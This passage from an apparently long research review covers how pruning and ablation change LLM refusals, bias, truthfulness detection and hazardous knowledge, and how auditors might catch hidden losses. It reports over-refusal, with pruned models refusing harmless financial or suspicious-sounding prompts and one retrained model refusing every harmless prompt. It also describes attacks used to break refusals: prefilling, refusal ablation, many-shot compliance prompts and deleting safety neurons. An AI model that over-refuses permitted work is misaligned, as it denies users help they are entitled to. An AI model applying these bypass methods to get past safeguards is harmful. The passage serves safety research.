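The team counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. At first this missed many of Llama's refusals because they had curly apostrophes in words like "can't". The corrected version matched a human reader's labels on 92% of 240 responses but still missed 12% of the refusals. An edit that only changes the wording of refusals can therefore look like a loss of safety. This happened when Liu and colleagues ablated 50 Qwen neurons, which changed the form of most refusals but produced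 little clear compliance.

### Refusals after pruning for efficiency

In 2024, Hong and colleagues reported that quantized models stayed much safer and more trustworthy than pruned ones. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up by removing half the weights from two Llama chat models. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, which selects weights based on both their size and how active their inputs are on the calibration text. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the models failed to refuse.

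| | Intact | Wanda, safety text | Wanda, general instructions | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain requests | 16 | 17 | 17 | 60 |
| Llama-2, with text added to defeat refusals | 9 | 13 | 24 | 35 |
| Llama-3, plain requests | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Llama-3, with text added to defeat refusals | 1 | 4 | 13 | – |

Wanda did no clear harm to either model on plain requests, but it did on harder ones, at least when the calibration text was general instructions without safety-related prompts. Calibrating on harmful requests and refusals instead avoided much of this loss. With only 100 requests, differences of three or four points could be chance, but a rise from 9% to 24% is unlikely to be. The team identified refusals by their wording, so some apparent failures may be unusual refusals or garbled text.

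The clearest case of models refusing less while their benchmark scores stay steady comes from Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*. They studied a common way to speed up mixture-of-experts models, which is to use only about two-thirds of the experts the router would normally select for each token. They gave nine models 472 harmful requests, with and without an instruction not to refuse, and used an automatic classifier to count harmful answers.

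With that instruction, the share of requests that received a harmful answer rose significantly in three of the nine models. It rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. Rerunning the intact models with the requests in a different order never changed the rate by more than 2.75 points, so noise doesn't explain the increases. Human annotators found a smaller increase of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, partly because the classifier had counted many incomplete answers as harmful. They found an increase of only 2.5 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could be due to chance.

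Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers to 7.6% of plain requests both before and after the reduction in experts, so testing with only plain requests would have missed the largest change. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became somewhat safer under the same reduction. Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean fewer refusals. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but it gave harmful answers 8.5 percentage points less often than the original.

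Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the total weight of the experts' outputs. A model multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight before adding the outputs together. Some models rescale these weights to keep their total constant, but in the three affected models the total falls when an expert is dropped. Reducing the total weight without dropping any experts was enough to increase harmful answers in all three. Dropping experts while restoring the total increased harmful answers only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, refusals apparently weakened because the experts' combined output was too small, rather than because particular experts were missing.

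Most of the change happened at the start of a response. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE responses that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. The team therefore ran all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switched to the reduced set. The changes in harmful answers shrank to between −0.6 and +1.3 points, and small batches of requests kept at least 85% of the speed gain. This protects only the opening, so it worked less well on some prompts that dictate how the answer must begin.

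### Bias and truthfulness

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested three pruned models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions that don't contain enough information to answer. The right choice is always "unknown". One of the other two options matches a stereotype, so random guessing would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time. The table shows the results for the models pruned with Wanda.

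| | Rise in perplexity, half of weights removed | Stereotyped answers, intact (%) | Half removed (%) | 70% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 46.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 33.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9 | 14.4 | 38.1 |

With half the weights removed, Mistral had by far the smallest rise in perplexity but was the only model to give more stereotyped answers; Gemma and Phi showed no overall increase in bias. Perplexity would therefore have been a misleading guide to which model had become more biased. Mistral's rate of stereotyped answers, 51.9%, was well above the rate expected from guessing, so it was choosing stereotypes and hadn't just lost the ability to answer "unknown".

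The results with 70% of the weights removed are harder to interpret. Rath and Maliakkal emphasize that the models then gave at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts on 47–59% of the questions where they had previously shown no bias. But a model that guessed independently among three answers each time would give at least one on $1-(2/3)^5$, or 87%, of the questions. Gemma's rate of stereotyped answers, 33.2%, is almost exactly what guessing would produce, so its increase may reflect a general loss of ability more than a new preference for stereotypes.

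Average bias scores can also hide changes in both directions. Rath and Maliakkal cite an earlier study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%.

Pruning can also make it harder to check whether a model is being truthful. Researchers have built lie detectors by training simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these classifiers became less accurate after Wanda removed half of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone relying on such a detector would not find this loss by testing the model's answers.

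The first remedy was to prune less in the layers where true and false statements were easiest to tell apart. This made detection worse, apparently because it removed important weights from other layers. A second version also protected the early layers and added truthfulness questions to the calibration text. It reached 88% accuracy with half the weights removed, and the pruned model did better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA improvement is weaker evidence because the added questions were adapted from that benchmark.

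### Keeping the parts that refusals need

If pruning methods remove safety-related parts of a model because ordinary text rarely uses them, an obvious solution is to measure which parts harmful prompts use and protect those. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, built a method that does this separately for each batch of prompts.

Patel and colleagues started from an existing method called probe pruning. It runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead to find which channels (entries in the lists of numbers passed between layers) are active, then skips the least important ones for that batch. Patel and colleagues also recorded how active each channel was on harmful and on benign prompts. Their version uses KL divergence to compare channel activity on new prompts with both records. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, it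 keeps the 30% of all channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then chooses the other channels to keep in the usual way. Otherwise it prunes as usual.

With 30% of the channels removed from Llama-2-7B, the protected model had a refusal rate of 57%, compared with 38% for ordinary probe pruning and 32% for random pruning. The paper's claim of refusal rates up to 50% higher at equal compute refers to the relative increase over ordinary probe pruning, a difference of 19 percentage points. The relative gains for the other two models were 37% and 13%.

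The protection was far from complete. The protected model matched the intact Llama's decisions to refuse or answer 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary pruned model, according to the paper's table (its text gives slightly different figures). The team reports no test of general ability. Some channels that are active on harmful prompts may represent the harmful subject rather than the decision to refuse, so the method could be protecting them unnecessarily.

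Toxicity scores can also mislead. Ordinary probe pruning raised the toxicity of Llama's responses from about 0.0075 to 0.044 at 20% pruning, but heavier pruning lowered it again. Patel and colleagues warn that this drop may only reflect flatter, less coherent text, which toxicity classifiers tend to rate as harmless.

Changing the pruning objective can help too. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a bias-related term to SparseGPT. Compared with ordinary SparseGPT, it reduced unsafe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 26.5% to 19.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.5% to 2.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Both versions were pruned, so these figures don't show how either compares with the intact model.

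### Pruning to make a model safer

Pruning can also be used to remove unsafe behavior, which reverses the main risk: the model may start refusing too much. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collected a model's own responses to unsafe prompts, sorted them into safe and unsafe with a classifier, and kept 32 varied examples of each. They then gave each weight a Wanda score on both sets, $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $S_{\text{safe}}$, counting only activity during the response, and ranked the weights by

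$$I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because a Wanda score multiplies a weight's size by the activity of its input, the size almost cancels, and the ranking mostly depends on which inputs are more active in unsafe responses than in safe ones.

The team removed weights in steps, each time taking 10% of the weights in the highest-scoring matrix and recalculating the scores, until about 3% of the model's weights were gone. The "greedy" version always takes the highest-scoring matrix, while "beam search" tries several sequences of removals and keeps the best. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, along with two methods that don't prune. A judge model rated utility from 1 to 10 on ordinary conversations.

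| | Unsafe responses (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| 3% removed in one pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Iterative, greedy | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Iterative, beam search | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |
| Prompt that puts safety first | 0 | 59.7 | 7.33 |
| Circuit breaking (retraining) | 0 | 100 | 8.16 |

Removing 3% of the weights in one pass ruined the model, while iterative pruning nearly eliminated unsafe responses and kept most of the model's utility. But refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. Other scores can miss this problem completely. The circuit-breaking model produced no unsafe responses and had the highest utility in the table, but it refused every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test.

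The examples used to choose what to prune may explain much of the over-refusal. Both sets of examples came from unsafe prompts, so the "safe" set probably consisted largely of refusals. It did little to make the method preserve helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. After pruning, Mistral refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%.

Beam search reduced unsafe responses in every model tested, but its effect on over-refusal varied. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 42.5% to 65.0% in Gemma-7B, from 17.7% to 25.3% in the larger Mistral-Nemo and from 40.2% to 43.0% in Qwen1.5-7B. They fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a Llama-3 variant whose earlier fine-tuning had damaged its safety training. That model's unsafe responses also fell, from 20.2% to 3.67%, but its utility dropped from 8.61 to 7.13. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*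 (2026) reports a similar dependence on earlier training. Removing weights behind harmful output increased refusals in models with safety training and reduced them in models without it.

Changed wording could account for some of the improvement in safety. Si and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if a classifier flagged it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "illegal" and "As an", so a harmful answer that begins by warning that the act is illegal would count as safe. If pruning made such warnings more common, the unsafe rate would fall even if the answers were otherwise unchanged.

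### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

The increase in over-refusal raises the question of whether helpfulness and harmlessness depend on the same components. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. Reward models score responses according to human preferences, and developers use them to train chat models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models to score responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. In each model, they zeroed the 10% of neurons that were most active on its training examples.

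They then tested whether the models gave the better of two responses the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before ablation, the harmlessness models were right on 98.7% of prompts that should be refused but only 5.8% of those that should be answered, because they nearly always scored the refusal higher. Ablation changed these figures to 71.2% and 32.8%. The helpfulness models had the opposite bias, which ablation also weakened.

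Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for one goal often suppress the other. But in both kinds of model, the scores on these prompts moved toward 50%, as one would expect if the damage had only weakened the models' preferences. The gain on prompts that deserved an answer is therefore poor evidence that the neurons were actively suppressing helpfulness.

In the models trained on both goals, ablating the most active neurons reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 52.4% on prompts they should refuse, little better than guessing, but only from 63.9% to 61.0% on prompts they should answer. Averaging the two would give a loss of 18 points and hide that nearly all of it came from the prompts they should refuse.

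Nearly half of the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness were shared between the two goals. In the models trained on both, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons selected only for harmlessness lowered it by just 1.2 and 0.8 points. In these small models, the neurons that mattered most for harmlessness also mattered for helpfulness, which would make it difficult to remove excessive caution without affecting both. The effects may also extend beyond refusals and helpfulness. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that removing one trained safety disposition shifted seemingly unrelated judgments in two model families.

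## When does a removal leave everything else intact?

Some removals do much less collateral damage than most of those described so far. The most widely tested of these targets harmful output. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* applies the sycophancy study's behavior-targeted pruning to Llama-3.1-8B and to the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

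The team wanted to weaken the models' ability to write harmful answers, rather than make them refuse more often. They disabled each model's refusals, collected the harmful answers it then wrote, and used these as the target set. The retain set contained general instructions, none related to safety. They then set five to ten of every million weights to zero, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama.

The team attacked the pruned models in several ways to see what they could still do. One attack, called prefilling, writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Another ablates the weights behind refusals. A classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless or a refusal) to 1 (specific and useful to someone with bad intentions). Pruning lowered scores sharply under most attacks, and a pruned model that could no longer refuse often wrote nonsense. The main exception was an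 attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. With 256 examples, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.43 to 0.24, and with 16 examples it didn't lower the score at all.

Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even though the team had excluded any malware examples that overlapped with the category being tested.

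The table shows what happened to other abilities in two of the models. The team supplied the opening words of the answer before measuring the explanations and false alarms, so that the models couldn't refuse.

| | Llama intact | Llama pruned | Qwen-14B intact | Qwen-14B pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score with prefilling | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 68 | 64 | 69 | 65 |
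| Average of several language tests (%) | 63 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
| Perplexity | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Explaining why a request is harmful (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless requests called harmful (%) | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Refusals to explain why a request is harmful (%) | 50 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Refusals of harmless financial questions (%) | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

General scores fell by a modest but noticeable four or five points. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, so the drop came from the particular weights removed. TriviaQA isn't an independent check here, because the team used it to decide how many weights to prune.

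The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, but only when the team wrote the beginning of the answer for them. Otherwise, they almost always refused. Llama also misclassified about a third of harmless requests as harmful.

The standard benchmarks missed the change in financial advice. The team wrote a separate test for it because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and ordinary financial questions might depend on the same weights. Llama began refusing most of these ordinary questions. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but apologized first 73% of the time. Harmless questions about medicine, law or computer security could be affected in the same way, but the team ran this kind of test only for finance. The team also translated harmful requests into nine languages, including Swahili and Javanese,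 but tested general abilities only in English.

The same method did less well on other targets. When the team pruned the 14-billion-weight Qwen model to stop it from refusing requests, its TriviaQA score didn't change and its average on the language tests rose by a point. But the share of harmful requests it recognized as harmful fell from 99% to 63%, though the comparison is inexact because only the intact model was given the start of its answer. In another experiment, the team removed weights that help a model generalize from bad advice to broader misbehavior. Removing weights chosen using bad advice about extreme sports significantly lowered Qwen's programming scores. The team suspects that its particular settings may be to blame. It found the drop only because its benchmarks included programming.

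### Skills that depend on a few heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* extends its mathematics result to six Llama and Qwen models and to programming, swearing and rhyming. Switching off five heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its GSM8K score by 60.5 points and its average on four general tests by 1.0. Switching off five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered a swearing score by 80 points and the general average by 0.5. The separation was weaker for programming, where removing five heads from the same Qwen model lowered a programming test score by 34.9 points and the general average by 3.7.

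To find the heads, the researchers switched off many random groups and recorded the accuracy $y_i$ after each one. They then fitted

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \text{noise}$$

where $\beta_0$ is the normal accuracy, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and 100 runs can't determine so many unknowns. The method works only if nearly all the effects are close to zero, so the fit includes a penalty that pushes them there. It also treats interactions between heads as noise, although these were large among the eleven heads in GPT-2.

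The general average covers HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, in which the model chooses between given answers. The paper's own results show that this average can miss large losses in other skills. Its search sometimes returned "universal heads", which affect many skills, and the researchers excluded these before reporting the clean removals. Removing one such head from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowers the programming score by 44.5 points and the mathematics score by 19.7, but the general average by only 1.9. Removing five supposedly programming-specific heads from the same model lowers the programming score by 36.0 points and the general average by 2.2. Someone who checked only programming and the general average would therefore judge the universal head to be the cleaner removal.

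The researchers also looked in two smaller Llama models for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measured with the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. Removing a single head reduced WMDP to chance, while the average of HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge held steady. But MMLU also fell to chance. The head seems to support answering multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject, and a team that left out MMLU could have concluded that it had removed only dangerous knowledge. The study didn't test refusals, languages other than English or long conversations, so even the cleaner removals could have affected them.

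### Removals that improve a task

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* looks for heads whose removal improves a task, using three models of about 3 billion weights and four tasks. For each model and task, the researchers switched off each head in turn, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 groups of one to three of these heads. They chose the best group on one set of questions and measured its effect on another.

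Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 improved from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some of the other gains are small enough to be uncertain, such as eight more correct answers out of 500 on a programming test. The researchers scored only the task they were trying to improve, so these results don't show whether the models got worse at other tasks.

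The paper's simplified theory gives a reason to expect losses. Suppose two tasks share one number $w$. Task A needs it to be 0 and task B needs it to be $a$, so their errors are

$$R_A = w^2 \qquad\qquad R_B = (w-a)^2$$

Training equally on both tasks gives the compromise $w = a/2$, with an error of $a^2/4$ on each. If one head supplies all of $w$, and nothing else the tasks need, removing it sets $w$ to zero. The error on task A falls to zero, but the error on task B quadruples to $a^2$. The paper doesn't establish that this is why the real models improved, but it shows that a head can harm one task without being a defect in the model.

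### Building parts that can be removed

All these studies look for a separation that training happened to produce, but developers can also try to create one. Cloud and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2024, called gradient routing. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, and in gradient routing developers set some gradients to zero depending on the training text, so that chosen material changes only a designated region of the network. They can then delete that region. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining, a model's long initial training on general text, and called their method selective gradient masking. Both methods require developers to plan the removal before the model learns the material.

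Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted this approach to finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then deletes them:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most often relative to general text. Add copies of them to the model and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. General text changes only the original experts and can't use the new ones, so the originals have to manage without them.
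3. Meanwhile, train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts and clean up what remains with a light version of RMU, an existing method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text and tries to preserve it on other text.

The table compares REX with nine methods that adjust a model's existing weights, all applied to a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model. "Hazardous biology" is the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the hazardous biology score after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science material. Jin and colleagues didn't report that score for two methods that had ruined the model. All values are percentages.

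| | Hazardous biology | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Hazardous biology after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 42.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| PDU | 47.8 | 78.2 | 84.7 | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| NPO | 76.4 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| SimNPO | 76.4 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 77.5 |
| SatImp | 80.4 | 80.6 | 44.1 | 70.3 | 82.7 |
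| WGA | 80.9 | 80.7 | 44.2 | 71.2 | 82.7 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 74.7 | 82.2 |
| CEU | 81.2 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 3.8 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 | – |

REX removed more of the hazardous knowledge than any other method that left the model usable, but MMLU fell by 5.2 points. The paper's summary gives a change of less than three points because it compares two versions of the model that had both gone through the procedure, one with the new experts and one without.

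Most of the loss was in neighboring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease in the three models that Jin and colleagues tested. For Qwen3.5, that works out to a loss of roughly 20 to 26 points in those subjects. The loss was visible because MMLU covers them. A loss of the same size in a neighboring field that no benchmark covers would have gone unnoticed.

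RMU alone did not measurably lower MMLU scores, but its removal was also shallower, since further training restored most of the hazardous knowledge. Some of the damage from REX may come from removing that knowledge more deeply, because legitimate and hazardous biology overlap.

The failures in the table show the risk of relying on one benchmark. CEU barely changed the model's MMLU score but nearly eliminated its ability to do school mathematics. The results were even more misleading when gradient difference was used to remove cybersecurity knowledge from the same model. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores all stayed within four points of their original values, but GSM8K fell to zero. The first three tests only require choosing an answer, while GSM8K requires writing one, so the model may have lost the ability to write coherent solutions.

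REX also sometimes damaged other abilities. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from a Gemma 4 model, MMLU fell by only 2.4 points, but GSM8K fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Their only other general benchmark, beyond those already mentioned, tested instruction following. None of these benchmarks measures refusals, long conversations or less common languages.

Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5 before the RMU cleanup left the hazardous-biology score at 62.9%, so much of the final reduction came from RMU. But restoring the new experts to the cleaned model raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they held most of what the model needed to answer these questions. The rest of the model also held a good deal until the cleanup. As a control, the team removed the same number of random original experts from a third model, Intern-S2, and its hazardous-biology score barely changed.

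### Retraining after a removal

Further training repaired most of the GSM8K damage in the Gemma 4 experiment, raising the score from 53.6% to 69.9%. But retraining can also restore what the developers wanted to remove, as it did for RMU. In the study of harmful output, training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers, though the answers were often less useful than the original models'.

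Jin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by putting the hazardous experts back, training the complete model, and then deleting those experts again. Most of what the model learns from text related to the hazardous subject goes into the experts they will delete. Qwen3.5 then scored 42.8% on hazardous biology, compared with 63.0% when they trained it without those experts.

Retraining can also protect a behavior by spreading it across more of the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, looked for neurons that respond differently to harmful requests and to very similar harmless ones. They deleted the most important of these "safety neurons", trained the model to prefer safe responses, and repeated both steps until all the safety neurons were gone. Any safe behavior then had to come from other parts of the model. Finally, they restored the deleted neurons.

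The retrained models were much harder to damage. When an attacker searched for safety neurons in Llama-3-8B and deleted them, harmful answers scored 0.81 out of 1 in the original model and 0.11 in the retrained one. This suggests that pruning aimed at something else would also be less likely to disable refusals by accident, but these attacks targeted safety directly.

The side effects seem small. The HellaSwag score rose from 64.9% to 67.3% in Llama-3-8B and fell from 60.3% to 58.0% in a small Gemma model. Llama refused one of 100 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, down from five, and Gemma refused four, up from two. However, the training data included 150 other prompts from the same over-refusal test, so these refusal counts are weak evidence about other kinds of harmless requests. Since the deleted neurons were restored at the end, results from the finished models don't measure the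 effect of removing them permanently.

Training can also concentrate a behavior. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly cuts the connections that matter least to a chosen behavior and trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original output. The method undoes any cut that lowers accuracy on the behavior by more than five points or raises perplexity on other text by more than 5%. In 30 of 32 combinations of behavior and model, it needed fewer connections than the best published method that doesn't retrain, by a factor of eight on average. On the Mary-and-John task, 24 heads were enough, compared with 61 without retraining.

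Concentrating an unwanted behavior first might make it easier to remove cleanly, but the study doesn't remove the behaviors it concentrates. Its safeguard also allows perplexity to rise by 5%, which is loose for targeted removal. A 5% rise is about 0.049 nats per token, three times the rise in loss on web text after the twelve cuts in GPT-2.

### Which conditions favor a clean removal?

The best-supported condition is that the unwanted behavior already depends on largely separate weights. When the harmful-output team tried the same method on factual knowledge, the models' ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to their trivia scores. The method therefore doesn't remove every target as cleanly as it removed harmful output.

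The separation between harmful output and useful abilities seems to develop with safety training. The team compared successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, allowing a loss of up to five points on TriviaQA and ablating refusals so that they couldn't account for the result. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after the model had been trained to imitate good answers, and by 83.1% after it had also been trained to prefer good answers to bad ones. In a Mistral model without explicit safety training, the reduction was only 12.2%. Among Qwen models, harmful output wasn't separable at 1.5 billion weights and was most separable at 14 and 32 billion. The team acknowledges that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. The team also measured usefulness with TriviaQA, so the results are mainly evidence of separation from trivia,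 and much weaker evidence of separation from financial advice.

A broad retain set should help, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that 412 general instructions protected the models better than 128 did, and that larger samples didn't help meaningfully more. That comparison tested the number of instructions rather than their variety, and Llama still refused most financial questions. The strongest evidence for variety comes from compression, where mixing in code and mathematics preserved those skills. None of the targeted removal studies described here varied the breadth of the retain set and then tested rare behaviors.

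Removing few components limits general disruption, but it can still harm other behaviors. Removing one universal head badly damaged a Qwen model's programming ability, and the sycophancy pruning weakened Llama's response to corrections even though it removed only 1,000 weights. Which components are removed matters more than how many. In the harmful-output study, pruning the second-highest-ranked group of weights instead of the top group, which was the same size, reduced harmfulness less in all three models and damaged Llama's ability to follow instructions more.

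There is good evidence that retraining can recover abilities that the training data covers and developers measure. Retraining is much less certain to restore rare behaviors, which may be missing from both the data and the tests. For example, the pruned Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues retrained without safety examples still refused far fewer unsafe prompts than the original.

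## How can an auditor look for losses that standard tests miss?

An auditor can test the behaviors that a removal is most likely to damage, then search for changes that nobody predicted. For example, Shapira and colleagues did part of such an audit after they removed 1,000 weights from Llama-3.1-8B to reduce sycophancy. They tested how the pruned model responds to corrections.

### Choosing the behaviors at risk

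The auditor starts with what the developer thinks the removed parts do, then lists other behaviors that depend on the same mechanism. If the removed weights make Llama take claims in its prompt into account, removing them could also make it worse at accepting a correction from a user who is right, using a lookup tool's answer instead of its memory, or following a company policy that has changed since training. The auditor should also test a related behavior that the mechanism shouldn't affect, such as learning made-up labels from examples, to see whether any damage is specific.

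Small differences between prompts can change how much loss an audit finds. Shapira and colleagues also varied whether the speaker asserted a new answer or only doubted the old one. After pruning, a reliable source that asserted the right answer had 53% less effect on Llama, but one that doubted a wrong answer had only 15% less, so an auditor who tested Llama only with doubts would have missed most of the loss. In Qwen, the drop was larger for doubts (34%) than for assertions (25%).

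The auditor should fix the prompts, the grading rules and the size of loss that counts as a regression before seeing the edited model. Otherwise the auditor can too easily find a reason to drop a slice that looks bad. A model that follows fewer claims isn't necessarily worse, so a better measure for grading is the gap between how often it follows good claims and how often it follows bad ones.

Withholding half the prompts in each slice from the developer also helps. If tests on the other half reveal damage, the developer will probably add those prompts to the retain set and prune again. The auditor then needs the withheld prompts to check whether the repair extends beyond the examples used to make it.

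### Adding slices for rare cases

The developer's theory of the mechanism may be wrong or incomplete, so the auditor also needs to group test prompts in ways that don't depend on it. Useful groupings include frequency in training text, language, domain and safety category. For frequency, the auditor can count facts in an open collection such as Dolma, as Wang and Bagci did, and sort them by how common both the subject and the answer are. For domains, the auditor can test ordinary questions that resemble forbidden ones, which is how the harmful-output study found that its pruned Llama refused most financial questions.

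Testing every combination of five frequency bands, ten languages, ten domains and ten safety categories isn't practical, because 5,000 combinations at 200 prompts each would take a million prompts. Testing the behavior at risk separately within each band, language, domain and safety category takes 35 slices and 7,000 prompts. For the sycophancy example, one slice might contain prompts from Amharic speakers correcting a local fact, another from nurses correcting a drug dose, and a third from users in crisis who insist that their friends would be better off without them. The model shouldn't agree with the users in crisis, so the removal could improve its responses to them.

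With 35 slices and the usual 5% threshold, one or two will look damaged by chance. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the first $k$ slices. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported losses to about 5%.

### Comparing the answers one by one

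An auditor should give the original and pruned models the same prompts, count losses and gains separately, and apply McNemar's test. For example, pruning lowered Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 77.6% to 74.4%, while a random removal of the same size lowered it only to 77.4%. The percentages fit a test of 500 questions, so the pruned model got 16 fewer right. That drop would be good evidence of damage if it came from 28 losses and 12 gains, but it could easily be chance if it came from 58 losses and 42 gains. An auditor can't work out the losses and gains from the published scores alone.

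Multiple-choice tests also miss changes in what a model writes. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model with a copy whose weights they had edited to change ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. On a test of personality and values that used only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the two models gave almost the same results. In longer answers, the edited model often digressed into politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union.

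Free-form tests need enough prompts to be useful. Shapira and colleagues asked their models for feedback on arguments and measured how often it was positive. Llama's rate was 54.5% before pruning, 50.0% after targeted pruning and 63.6% after random pruning. Those percentages fit a set of only 22 arguments. With a set that size, Llama gave one fewer positive response after targeted pruning and two more after random pruning.

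One answer per prompt may not be enough either, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer when the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The auditor should therefore sample each prompt in a safety slice repeatedly, and graders shouldn't know which model wrote the answers.

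### Removing random components as a control

A matched random control shows whether the choice of components matters. To build theirs, Shapira and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix into ten groups by size, counted the targeted weights in each group, and randomly drew the same number of other weights from it. Without this matching, removing random weights might do less harm simply because they were smaller or in less important matrices.

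Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough set of controls in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, a study of "keystone neurons", which stay highly active across general, mathematical, programming and multilingual prompts. A neuron here is a row or column of a weight matrix. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy (in percent) changed when they switched off keystone neurons or random ones.

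| Neurons switched off | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | EvalPlus (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
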